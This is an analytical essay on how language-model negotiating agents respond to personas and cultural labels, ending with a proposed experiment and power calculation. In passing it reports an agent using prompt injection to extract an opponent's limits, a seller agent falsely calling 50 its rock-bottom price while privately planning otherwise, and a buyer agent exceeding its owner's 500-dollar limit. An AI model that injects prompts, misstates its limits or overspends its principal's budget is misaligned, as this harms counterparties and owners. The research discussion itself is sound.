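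Looking only at the final result can also hide a difference in strategy. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of language models gained about the same overall from trading. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people made bolder ones that others rejected more often. Differences can also appear only after the opening offers. In Eom and Khandwekar's Korean negotiations, the buyers' opening offers hardly differed from the English ones, but the sellers' later concessions did.

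### A curve for concessions

Shah and colleagues also propose a way to describe the whole sequence of offers. They fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

$$y(x) = d + b \tanh(ax - c)$$

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the offer. The offers move around the level *d*, and *b* is half the total distance the agent covers. A larger *a* makes the agent concede faster, and *c* shifts its concessions earlier or later.

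The curve is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Its two sharpest bends are 1.32/|*a*| turns apart, and the fastest conceding happens between them. For a negotiation of *T* turns, the share of the time outside this window is

$$\text{CRI} = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

CRI stands for "Concession-Rigidity Index". If *a* is 0.66 and the negotiation lasts ten turns, the window is two turns long and the index is 0.8. This means that the agent holds firm for most of the negotiation and concedes in a short burst. An index near 0 means that the agent concedes steadily. In free conversation, human sellers scored 0.72 and human buyers 0.64, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.58 as a seller and 0.008 as a buyer.

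The exact scores deserve little weight because these negotiations lasted only five or six turns, and a curve with four parameters can fit almost any handful of offers. For an experiment on labels, reporting the opening offer and the share of the total concession made in the first half of the negotiation would probably be enough.

### Seven personas in the Buy-Sell game

Prompts can change the deal, as Bianchi and colleagues showed early on by giving GPT-4 cunning and desperate personas. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to six models and seven personas, including a control with no particular character. They ran 1,737 rounds of the Buy-Sell game with the usual limits of 40 and 60.

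| Persona | Average price when selling | Average price when buying |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 52.3 |

A competitive seller got 8.4 more than the control, which is 42% of the bargaining zone. The choice of persona mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Average selling prices ranged from 43.6 to 56.0 across personas, and across models from 40.1 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 55.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

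These averages count every draw as a price of 50, but a draw could be a failed negotiation or a deal at exactly 50. Draws made up only 5.5% of the rounds, so this can't explain the large gaps, but it does mean the table can't show whether a persona made agents more likely to leave without a deal.

The personas also affected sellers more than buyers, which may help explain why only the seller gained in the Marwadi result even though both agents had the same instruction. If the effects simply add up, making both sides competitive would raise the price by 3.8, because the seller's persona raises it by 8.4 and the buyer's lowers it by 4.6. Making both sides cunning would raise it by about 3.6. The Marwadi lead in the first version of *The Language of Bargaining* was 5.4, so a label that made both agents bargain harder could have produced much of it. This is some evidence for the stereotype explanation,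 but it relies on adding averages from different models, and chance may have inflated the Marwadi lead.

### What the personas tell the agent to do

However, these personas consist mostly of instructions about tactics. The competitive prompt describes a "cutthroat negotiator" and tells the agent to push aggressively and spend as little as possible. The desperate prompt tells the agent to "beg and plead to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the game's currency).

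In the sample negotiation that Jeon and colleagues print, the seller has this desperate prompt, even though a seller isn't spending anything. If the other desperate sellers had the same prompt, it's no surprise that they did no better than the control. Desperate buyers, by contrast, paid 4.3 less. The effect of a persona can depend on whether its tactic suits the role.

The phrase "Marwari trader" contains no such orders. For it to raise the price, the agent would have to associate the community with a trait such as shrewdness, and then bargain for more because of that trait. The persona experiments make the second step plausible, because agents given a description of a hard bargainer do get better prices. They don't test whether a community's name is enough to make an agent bargain that way.

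Personality prompts are less explicit than tactic instructions, but they come close to describing how to bargain. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), personality traits had the strongest and most consistent effects in simulated hiring negotiations, and agreeable agents scored fewer points whether the stakes were high or low. An agreeable person gives way more easily, more or less by definition, so the prompt gave the agents a reason to concede that the name of a place or language doesn't.

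Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting an agent's personality in numbers, for example warmth at 50 out of 100 and dominance at 70. This would let researchers vary a trait in small steps. But they warn that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not change behaviour as much as one from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same setting differently. An effect found with one model and one setting is therefore weak evidence about other models or settings.

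### Warm agents and dominant agents

The largest body of evidence comes from a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). In it, 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and the organisers ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. The final round had one distributive negotiation, over the sale of a chair, and two integrative ones, over a rental contract and a job. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

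GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests. The researchers then estimated how an agent's results in each negotiation depended on the two scores:

$$\text{outcome} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{warmth} + \beta_2 \times \text{dominance} + \text{error}$$

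Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warm agents earned more for themselves than cold ones and left the other agent more satisfied. But in the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Their overall advantage came from reaching more deals. Dominant agents, by contrast, got better terms when they made a deal but reached deals less often. An experimenter who looked only at completed deals would wrongly conclude that warmth hurt the agents' results.

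The low score for agreeable agents in the hiring simulations may fit this pattern. If most of those negotiations ended in a deal anyway, agreeableness would have added few deals to offset the worse terms.

In the transcripts, warm agents expressed more gratitude, used more positive language and asked more questions. Asking questions is a tactic, because an agent that finds out what a landlord cares about can offer it in exchange for a lower rent. The competition therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from a friendly tone and how much from what the agents learned.

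The participants also chose how warm to make their prompts, so people who wrote warm prompts may have been better negotiators or better prompt writers. Some of the most successful agents used techniques that had little to do with personality. One of the best at claiming value used prompt injection, inserting text that got the opposing agent to reveal what it was willing to offer. The injecting agent ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction. The agent that earned the most points in the integrative negotiations worked through a detailed analysis before it started and hid it from the other side.

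### The cowboy who wanted a bicycle

The best evidence that instructions may change only the tone comes from a real market, described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade belongings on behalf of its employees. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers went into their agent's system prompt. The agents then posted offers and haggled in Slack, with a budget of 100 dollars per person and no further human input.

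Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. The employees exchanged the actual goods after only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. All the agents in that run and one other used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

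One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that would talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Claude played the part fully, with dusty trails, holes in its boots and a tear in its eye. When it wanted a bicycle, another agent suggested about 75 dollars for an old folding bike. The cowboy offered 55, the seller proposed 65, and the cowboy accepted. The price was the midpoint between the two earlier offers, a very ordinary result.

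The cowboy pleaded poverty, which might help a buyer get a discount, but its advertisement had already said it could spend up to 100 dollars. In another run, the same buyer got the same bike for 38 dollars from a seller agent that used Haiku. The cowboy persona may still have affected the price, since Rowan's instructions were the same in all four runs and nobody knows what a plain-spoken agent would have paid. But the example shows that an agent can fully adopt a stock character in its speech while its offers look normal.

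### Did aggressive instructions matter?

Some employees asked their agents to be nice to their colleagues, while others wanted them to negotiate hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had asked for it got about 6 dollars more per item, but in their interviews they had also asked for prices about 26 dollars higher on average. After accounting for these higher asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect from the request for aggressive bargaining.

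The table compares these results with the effects of having the better model. The approximate 95% ranges follow from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

| Comparison | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: price, allowing for asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Aggressive seller: chance of selling an item | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |
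| Opus seller instead of Haiku: price | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus buyer instead of Haiku: price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions. Most of the estimates support this, but their ranges overlap a lot. An aggressive buyer might have saved 3 dollars per item, which is more than the estimated benefit of using Opus and substantial given an average price of about 20 dollars. This experiment could easily have missed a saving of that size.

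The result is more informative for sellers. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, competitive sellers got about 18% more than the control. On a 20-dollar item, that would be about 3.50 dollars, just outside Project Deal's range. So a request for aggressive bargaining probably didn't affect prices that much in Project Deal, but an effect half that size is still possible.

The effect of the model is easier to measure than the effect of the instructions. Many people had Opus in one run and Haiku in another, so Anthropic could compare results for the same person and even the same item. It never varied the instructions, so comparing aggressive and friendly bargainers means comparing different people selling different things, and there were only 69 people. Any mistakes Claude made in sorting the interviews would also tend to make the effect of the instructions look smaller.

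Controlling for the asking price was reasonable here because the employees set it before their agents did anything. In an experiment on identity labels, controlling for it could be a serious mistake. If a "Marwari trader" agent chose to open 26 dollars higher, that would be part of the label's effect, and controlling for it could hide a real change in strategy.

The market was also unusually gentle, since the traders were colleagues with 100 dollars of free money and both sides of every deal used a Claude model. The owners weren't present while their agents bargained, which may also matter, because *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how an agent negotiates. No agent was given a cultural identity, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of cultural labels. It does show that an agent similar to current ones can follow a persona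 enthusiastically without obviously benefiting its owner.

Other studies have also found that the choice of model affects the price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. The employees in Project Deal couldn't tell the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06.

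### Prompts that carry their authors' habits

Prompts mattered a great deal in another experiment, reported in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026). Each participant wrote one prompt for an agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling one. The seller could get 18,000 dollars elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for 22,000, so the bargaining zone was 4,000 dollars wide. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked, and they all had the same goal because their bonuses depended on how much their agents gained.

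Results varied among the agents at least as much as among people who negotiated over the same car in person, though the agents' results should have been similar if they had all pursued that goal in the same way. The characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17% of the variation, and embeddings of the prompts (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) explained 63%.

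The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so a writer could influence them only through the prompt. This is different from an agent treating someone worse because of a name or a race. According to *Agentic Interactions*, the writers' gender and personality helped to explain how well the agents did, and some of these effects were the reverse of those in negotiations between people. A group that does worse when bargaining in person may therefore do better when writing instructions for an agent, so a model won't necessarily reproduce the differences found among people.

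In a 2026 interview on the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Alex Imas explained the results by saying that parts of a prompt unrelated to the goal can evoke different personas in the model. If so, an identity label could do the same. But the participants wrote whole strategies, which differed in tactics as well as tone. For example, Imas says that people bargaining in person often split the difference, while agents did so when instructed to. The 63% includes the effect of such instructions, so it doesn't measure how much the incidental wording mattered.

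This also helps explain why prompts mattered so much here and so little in Project Deal, a tension Anthropic points out. The people selling the Camry had money at stake and wrote and tested detailed playbooks, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a preference or two in a short interview. One employee's instruction was to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". An identity label gives an agent even less guidance than that, so Project Deal seems the closer comparison.

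Andrey Fradkin, who interviewed Imas, argued that people will probably hand bargaining to specialised agents, which would be less sensitive to how their users write. Imas agreed that designers could avoid the problem. He described the experiment as proof that the problem exists, and doesn't claim that real markets will show as much variation.

### When words and actions come apart

A model's description of how a Marwari trader bargains might be a poor guide to how the model bargains when it plays one. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), Amogh Mannekote and colleagues asked models to predict how people with certain traits would behave in a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who may return some of it. When the models then played those people, their behaviour was often inconsistent with their predictions, even when the predictions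 were plausible. So a model can describe a stereotype fluently without acting on it, and it might also act on one it wouldn't describe.

An agent's messages can be just as misleading about what it is doing. In the sample negotiation from Jeon and colleagues, the desperate seller begged and claimed to be on its knees, but in its private reasoning it calmly planned to open high and leave room for concessions. It opened at 80, twice its cost. Near the end it called 50 its "absolute rock bottom price", although it could have gone down to 40. In its own private reasoning, the buyer dismissed the opening plea as a tactic. It later took the seller's emotional state as a sign that 50 really was the limit and accepted, so the show of desperation may well have helped the seller.

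Agents also do not always follow the limits in their instructions. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay 900.

Some models keep to fixed habits even when the prompt gives them good reason to change. Shah and colleagues told the house buyers and sellers that they had a strong or weak alternative to the deal, and plenty of time or little. A seller with another good offer and no hurry should get a higher price than one with neither. With o4-mini as both agents, the strong seller got a median of $226,300 and the weak one got $235,000. When the prompt included background information about the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six combinations of strength and weakness.

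That background information sometimes had a much larger effect than bargaining power. It described the house and comparable ones nearby, and left both sides' limits the same. GPT-4.1-mini settled at 225,000 in all six situations without it and at between 230,000 and 233,800 with it, a rise of at least half the bargaining zone. The strong seller and the weak seller both got 232,500 when the information was included. A cultural label could change such a model's price just by adding text to the prompt, even if what the label implies about bargaining had no effect.

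Shah and colleagues tested only small models when they concluded that better models don't negotiate better. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on realistic cases from a business school's negotiation course and found that it matched or outperformed students who had taken the course. A model that negotiates this well is less likely to open at the other side's limit out of habit. It may also be better at working out what a shrewd trader would do, so a label could affect the price more in newer models.

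## How to separate cultural sensitivity, stereotype and artefact

If a "Marwari trader" agent charges more than one without that label, it probably does so because of its training text. Cultural knowledge and stereotype both come from that text, so this explanation doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how the agent applies what it has learned, and researchers can test that without knowing which texts it learned from.

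The four tests are whether the agent's behaviour agrees with data on real people, whether agents from one group differ from each other as much as real members do, whether the behaviour changes with the setting, and whether facts about the individual override it. A good case to try them on is a seller agent with the prompt "You are a Marwari. You are a poor haggler and usually accept the first serious offer." Anyone who knows many Marwaris has probably met someone like this, though he contradicts the stereotype.

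### Agreement with human data

The best evidence that an agent's behaviour reflects how a group bargains would be prices that match those of real members in the same game. An agent prompted to act as a Marwari seller who haggles poorly should be compared with Marwari sellers who haggle poorly, because prices that matched the average Marwari seller's would not reflect the haggling skill described in the prompt. Collecting this data would require recruiting Marwari sellers, measuring how well they haggle in a separate task, and then having them play the Buy-Sell game.

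Matching the average price isn't enough either. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compares whole distributions of answers to questions about values. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It measures this distance between a model's answers and those of people in a country, with and without a prompt that names the group, and defines improvement as how much the prompt reduces it.

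The same method would work for prices. Suppose half of the real sellers get 46 and half get 54, while an agent with the label always gets 50. The averages match, but every real price is 4 away from the agent's, so the distance is 4. An agent without the label that always gets 47 is 1 away from half of the sellers and 7 away from the rest, so its average distance is also 4. By this measure, the label does not bring the agent closer to real sellers.

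In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge how polite or offensive texts were. Most models' judgements were closer to those of White participants than to those of Asian or Black participants. Identity prompts, which told a model which group to answer for, didn't consistently bring its judgements closer to that group's and sometimes moved them further away.

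A model can also reproduce what people think their community expects instead of what they value themselves. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about both. When models simulated members of these communities, their answers were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to people's own values. A model could likewise reproduce what Marwaris say about how Marwaris haggle and still be wrong about the prices they would accept.

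### Spread within the group, and measures of caricature

The agents need different ages, towns, trades and temperaments, because repeating one prompt a hundred times doesn't simulate a hundred different Marwaris. Researchers could also ask the model to invent a hundred Marwari sellers, without hinting at how well they bargain. If none of them is a poor haggler, the sample leaves out people who certainly exist.

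Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, offer several measures of how well a model preserves such variation. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and gave seven models a short profile of each: age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. The models then had to predict that person's answers to 55 questions. Two of the measures together come close to a definition of caricature:

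$$\text{variance ratio} = \frac{\text{spread within a group, model}}{\text{spread within a group, people}}$$

$$\text{bias amplification} = \frac{\text{difference between groups, model}}{\text{difference between groups, people}}$$

A caricature makes the members of a group too similar (a variance ratio below 1) and the groups too different (bias amplification above 1). Suppose real Marwari and Punjabi sellers get 50 and 48 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. If a model's sellers get 54 and 47, with a standard deviation of 1, the variance ratio is 0.2 and the bias amplification is 7/2 = 3.5. In the survey experiment, six of the seven models had a variance ratio below 1, and five exaggerated the differences between groups.

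Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed a different measure in 2023 that can be applied to an agent's messages. It checks, among other things, whether a simulated person's text reflects the persona more than the topic. A seller who keeps mentioning his Marwari ancestors while selling a bicycle would count as a caricature.

Zhong and colleagues rely mainly on what they call the homogenisation rate. This is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers are. If a random member of the same group took the model's place, the rate would be about 50%. It was 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

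They interpret these rates as stereotyping, which seems too harsh for a model given only six demographic facts about a person. With so little information, the safest guess is close to the group's average, so a careful statistician would also score far above 50%. A low rate isn't necessarily good either. Llama 3.1 8B scored 28%, and its predictions were slightly less accurate with the profile than without it. High rates are a problem when the agents are supposed to represent a whole population, or when the model is given better information about the individual and doesn't use it.

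### Response to the setting

People's priorities depend heavily on the situation. Yao and colleagues had participants complete a general values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The questionnaire answers predicted which of two values a person would put first only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on questions about law and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on personal life choices.

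A label effect that doesn't change with context is suspicious. If the Marwari label adds 5 to the price whether the buyer is a stranger, a cousin or a customer of twenty years, the agent is probably applying one trait to everyone in the group.

The seller described as a poor haggler can be tested more precisely in a shop with fixed prices. Nobody haggles there, so his weakness shouldn't lose him any money. An agent that still offers a discount is acting out "poor haggler" without regard for the setting, and one that asks for more than the marked price is acting out "Marwari" in the same way.

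### Giving way to individual facts

Suppose a seller with no description gets 47 on average, a seller with only the Marwari label gets 52, and a seller described only as a poor haggler gets 43. If the agent gives information about the individual more weight than the stereotype, adding the label to the poor haggler should hardly change his price, leaving it at 43 or 44. If he gets 48, the label is still adding its full 5, as if the prompt contained no information about how he bargains.

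The informative comparison is between poor hagglers with and without the Marwari label. Showing that the Marwari poor haggler gets less than other Marwari sellers wouldn't be enough, because almost any agent will sell for less after reading that it usually accepts the first serious offer.

The wording of the fact matters too. An agent may take "poor haggler" to mean poor by Marwari standards, in which case a somewhat higher price would be reasonable. People often shift their standards like this, as when they call a woman tall at a height they would call average in a man. A concrete fact, such as "You sold your last ten items at the buyer's first offer", mostly avoids the problem.

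Zhong and colleagues come closest to testing whether models rely less on a stereotype when they have information about the individual, but the results are hard to interpret. When they replaced the demographic profile with a conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. They suggest that individual details in a conversation override the stereotype.

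The predictions moved away from the group but didn't get closer to the person's own answers. The average correlation between the predictions and those answers was 0.61 with the profile, 0.54 with the career conversation, 0.57 with the investment conversation and 0.58 with no information about the person. For four of the seven models, both kinds of conversation gave less accurate predictions than no information. This isn't very surprising, because Zhong and colleagues had models write the conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained no real evidence about that person's values.

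Zhong and colleagues also tested four models on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots, and three again moved away from the group's average. This comparison measured only distance from that average, so it can't show whether the answers fitted the person better.

In another small experiment, GPT-5.1 received the profile plus some values taken from the survey, as a kind of memory of the user. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Those values correlate with demographics, so moving closer to the group could be reasonable. A fact that contradicts the stereotype is a better test because it should push the price in the opposite direction.

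Passing this test doesn't prove that a model has cultural knowledge. It could have a crude stereotype of Marwaris and stop using it as soon as the prompt contradicts it, as people often do. An agent that fails, however, is stereotyping even if its average price for Marwaris is accurate.

### Guessing the group from the behaviour

A model can play a member of a group badly for reasons other than stereotyping. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, point out that the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and the difficulty of producing an answer from scratch can all distort the result. They therefore reverse the task with inverse prompting, where the model has to infer which group a person belongs to from their behaviour.

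The data cover the difficulties that readers in India, Mexico and the United States had in understanding English book reviews. Four models (Aya-23, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) had to infer the readers' country from the behaviour of real and simulated readers, and they did better with the real ones. If the models knew only caricatures, they should have done better with the simulated readers, who should fit a caricature more closely than real people do. At the level of individual readers, performance dropped and was nearly equal for real and simulated behaviour.

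To test for caricature in bargaining, a researcher could show the model a seller's offers, say 58, 55 and 52, with all names and messages removed, and ask whether the seller is Marwari, Gujarati or Punjabi. If the model easily recognises simulated Marwari sellers but can't tell real ones from other sellers, the simulated ones are caricatures.

The Marwari who haggles poorly would be a useful test case here. A model that relies on the stereotype will confidently assign his offers to some other community, while one that accounts for how much Marwaris vary should treat three offers as very little evidence. The model should therefore assign a probability to each community to show how uncertain it is.

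An obvious weakness of inverse prompting is that a model may recognise how a group bargains but not use that knowledge when it bargains itself. Similarly, models' predictions of how people would behave in a trust game often differed from how the models behaved when role-playing those people.

### Steering a model from the inside

With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine and change the activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way from prompt to answer. Activation steering uses them to push a model towards a culture without naming it in the prompt:

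1. Write many pairs of prompts that are identical except that one of each pair includes a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations in one layer at the end of each prompt.
3. Average the activations for the prompts with the sentence and subtract the average for those without it. The result is the steering vector.
4. Give the model a new prompt without the sentence, and add the vector to that layer's activations for every token it writes.

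In symbols, the activation *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to study the gap between the cultural knowledge models contain and what they use in their answers. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but when the question specified Japan, it answered green, the usual colour there. The model therefore had the local knowledge, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

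The researchers found the same gap in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali when they asked questions with one American and one local answer. Adding a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" to the prompt closed most of it. This makes it more plausible that the word "Marwadi" alone could trigger associations with a community, though recognising a likely Turkish name is a much simpler task than bargaining as a Turkish person would.

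They then steered Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model. It chose the local answer to Turkish questions 56% of the time without help, 70% with steering and 91% with an explicit sentence about living in Turkey. They tested open-ended text with 24 prompts, such as requests for a local recipe or a story about a boy and his kite. GPT-4o compared the texts in pairs and judged which was more stereotypical and which was more faithful to the culture. Higher scores in the table mean more stereotyped or more faithful text.

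| Language | Stereotyped, explicit prompt | Stereotyped, steered | Faithful, explicit prompt | Faithful, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| English | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| French | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Steered text was less stereotyped in every language except French and more faithful in every language except Turkish. But each score has a margin of error of about 0.06 to 0.10, so only the drop in stereotyping in English and the gain in faithfulness in Bengali are clearly larger than the uncertainty. Steering also made the text less local than the explicit prompt did, and a story that mentions Turkey less often has fewer chances to include clichés about it. No one from the cultures described judged the texts.

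Some of the examples also show how coarse the vectors are. When Veselovsky and colleagues steered the model towards Turkey and asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke, which comes from the Levant. Steering towards Bangladesh produced a dance from Tamil Nadu, in southern India. Vectors this coarse are unlikely to distinguish Marwaris from Gujaratis.

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors from interpretable features. It finds these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another responds to Indian food and institutions.

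The researchers collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries and picked out the features that best predicted which country a statement was about. For each country, they averaged these features and subtracted the average for the other countries. They then converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own activations while the model wrote.

Two language models compared the steered text with text from an explicit prompt ("I am from India"). With Gemma 2 9B, the steered text won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity (the use of less familiar cultural content), it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with the explicit prompt raised the wins to 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. For India, steering alone won 15 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 5. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone did worse than the explicit prompt and helped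 only when combined with the country's name.

Khanuja and colleagues chose the steering strength in a way that favours steering. For each country, they took the smallest strength at which the steered text scored higher than the explicitly prompted text and remained fluent. Unless they made this choice on separate prompts, the win rates are probably too high. They also didn't measure stereotyping, which can occur even in text with rare cultural content. For example, an agent could mention an obscure Marwari festival and still treat every Marwari as a miser.

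Both studies suggest that an identity prompt doesn't bring out everything a model has learned about a culture. A model that plays a Marwari seller as a caricature may therefore have learned more about Marwari culture than the caricature shows. But these experiments concern recipes and stories, and nobody appears to have steered a bargaining agent with cultural features.

A bargaining version could test the stereotype explanation quite directly. Researchers would make a "hard bargainer" vector from prompts with and without an instruction to open high and concede slowly. They could then check whether the word "Marwari" alone moves the activations in that direction, and subtract the vector from the Marwari seller's activations while it bargains. If the price falls from 52 to 47, the label may act through an association with hard bargaining. But if subtracting the vector also lowers the plain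 seller's price by 5, the subtraction softens any seller, and the drop doesn't explain the label's effect. Even a clean result would not show whether the association is accurate, because the same vector could carry either knowledge or a stereotype.

### From behaviour to documents

None of these methods can trace a high price to particular texts. A steering vector shows what a model has learned, but many different collections of text could have taught it the same thing. The first version of *The Language of Bargaining* acknowledges that testing an explanation based on training text requires access to that text, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs. Statistical methods can estimate how much a single document influenced an answer, but they need both the documents and the model's internal numbers.

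The alternative is to control what a model is trained on. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) further trained models on known books and compared their answers with those of the original model. The prompts covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and each model answered every prompt 50 times. Since the books were the main difference between the models, changes in the answers could reasonably be attributed to the books.

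Researchers could train one copy of a model on the hostile special issue of *Chand* that Komatsu studied, and another on Marwari merchants' own memoirs and diaries. Each copy would then play a "Marwari" selling the same item. If only the first charged more, this would show that such texts can produce the effect. It wouldn't show that they did so in GPT-4o, which may have learned the stereotype from film dialogue, jokes or newspaper comments.

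### An experiment with five factors

For the price itself, the most useful next step is an experiment that varies separately the things that earlier experiments varied together. It could use the Buy-Sell game with its usual limits of 40 and 60, and vary five factors:

- **Language.** The agents bargain in English or Hindi. Every prompt includes the same instruction about which language to use, even in English. Hindi is a better choice than Marwari because models write it much more fluently, and because the language then no longer shares its name with the community.
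- **Label.** An agent has no label, or belongs to an invented community, a trading community or a non-trading one. The trading label could be "You are a Marwari", without the word "trader". The non-trading label could be "You are a Kodava", after a community in southern India better known for soldiers and coffee growers.
- **Tactic.** Some agents have no label but have an instruction to bargain hard.
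- **Side.** The label or tactic goes to the seller, the buyer or both.
- **Individual facts.** Some sellers' prompts add that the seller sold the last ten items at the buyer's first offer.

The three labels and one tactic are each given to the seller, the buyer or both, which makes 12 conditions. The plain game is the 13th. Four more conditions add the contradicting fact to the plain seller and to each of the three labelled sellers, bringing the total to 17. Running all 17 in two languages gives 34 conditions, or cells.

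Each type of label needs more than one example. If the only trading community is the Marwaris, the result may reflect that word more than traders in general, so the test should also include Gujaratis, Sindhis and Chettiars. The invented names need checking, because a made-up word can resemble a real one. The wording should also vary, because an effect that appears with only one wording is probably an artefact. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* draws persona formats from 47 earlier papers, and these could provide the variations.

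The explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | Stereotype | Cultural knowledge | Wording or language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented community against no label | Little change | Little change | As much change as with a real community |
| Trading against non-trading sellers | Traders get more, perhaps by an exaggerated amount | The gap matches that between real sellers | No consistent gap |
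| Tactic instruction against trading label | Both raise the price, with similar patterns of offers | The label's pattern matches real sellers | Only the tactic raises the price reliably |
| Hindi against English, no label | Little change, unless Hindi evokes a stereotype too | Any change matches real Hindi speakers | The price changes without a label |
| Trading label on the buyer | Lower price, or no change if the stereotype fits only sellers | The price matches what real buyers pay | No reason for the effect to reverse with the role |
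| Contradicting fact, with and without trading label | The label still raises the price | The label makes little difference | Any label may still shift the price, whatever it means |

The invented community serves as a placebo. If it raises the price by 2 and the Marwari label raises it by 5, roughly 3 comes from the model's associations with "Marwari" and the rest from naming any community in the prompt. The tactic instruction checks whether hard bargaining can change prices in the game. If sellers told to open high don't get more, finding no label effect is uninformative.

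Stereotype and cultural knowledge are the hardest to separate, because both predict a gap between trading and non-trading sellers. Without data from real sellers, only the comparison using the contradicting fact clearly separates them. A smaller follow-up could vary whether the buyer is a stranger or a regular customer.

Researchers should separately record opening prices, final prices, failed deals and deals that break an agent's price limit. A deal that breaks a limit could easily be mistaken for shrewd bargaining. In the first version of *The Language of Bargaining*, GPT-4o as a Marwadi seller had an average advantage of 25.6 against one of its opponents. That corresponds to an average price of 65.6, although the buyer's limit was 60.

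### How many games it would take

The number of games depends on the size of the effect, the spread of the results and the risk of missing a real effect. The usual choice is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a 5% significance level. Take the original Marwadi gap of 5.4 as the effect and the English standard deviation of 12.4 as the spread. The number of games needed in each cell is then

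$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 12.4^2}{5.4^2} \approx 83$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. This formula assumes that the games are independent, which repeated games of the same pairing aren't. With ten games per pairing and a correlation of 0.3 between them (an assumption, since nobody has published the figure), the number has to be multiplied by

$$1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.3 = 3.7$$

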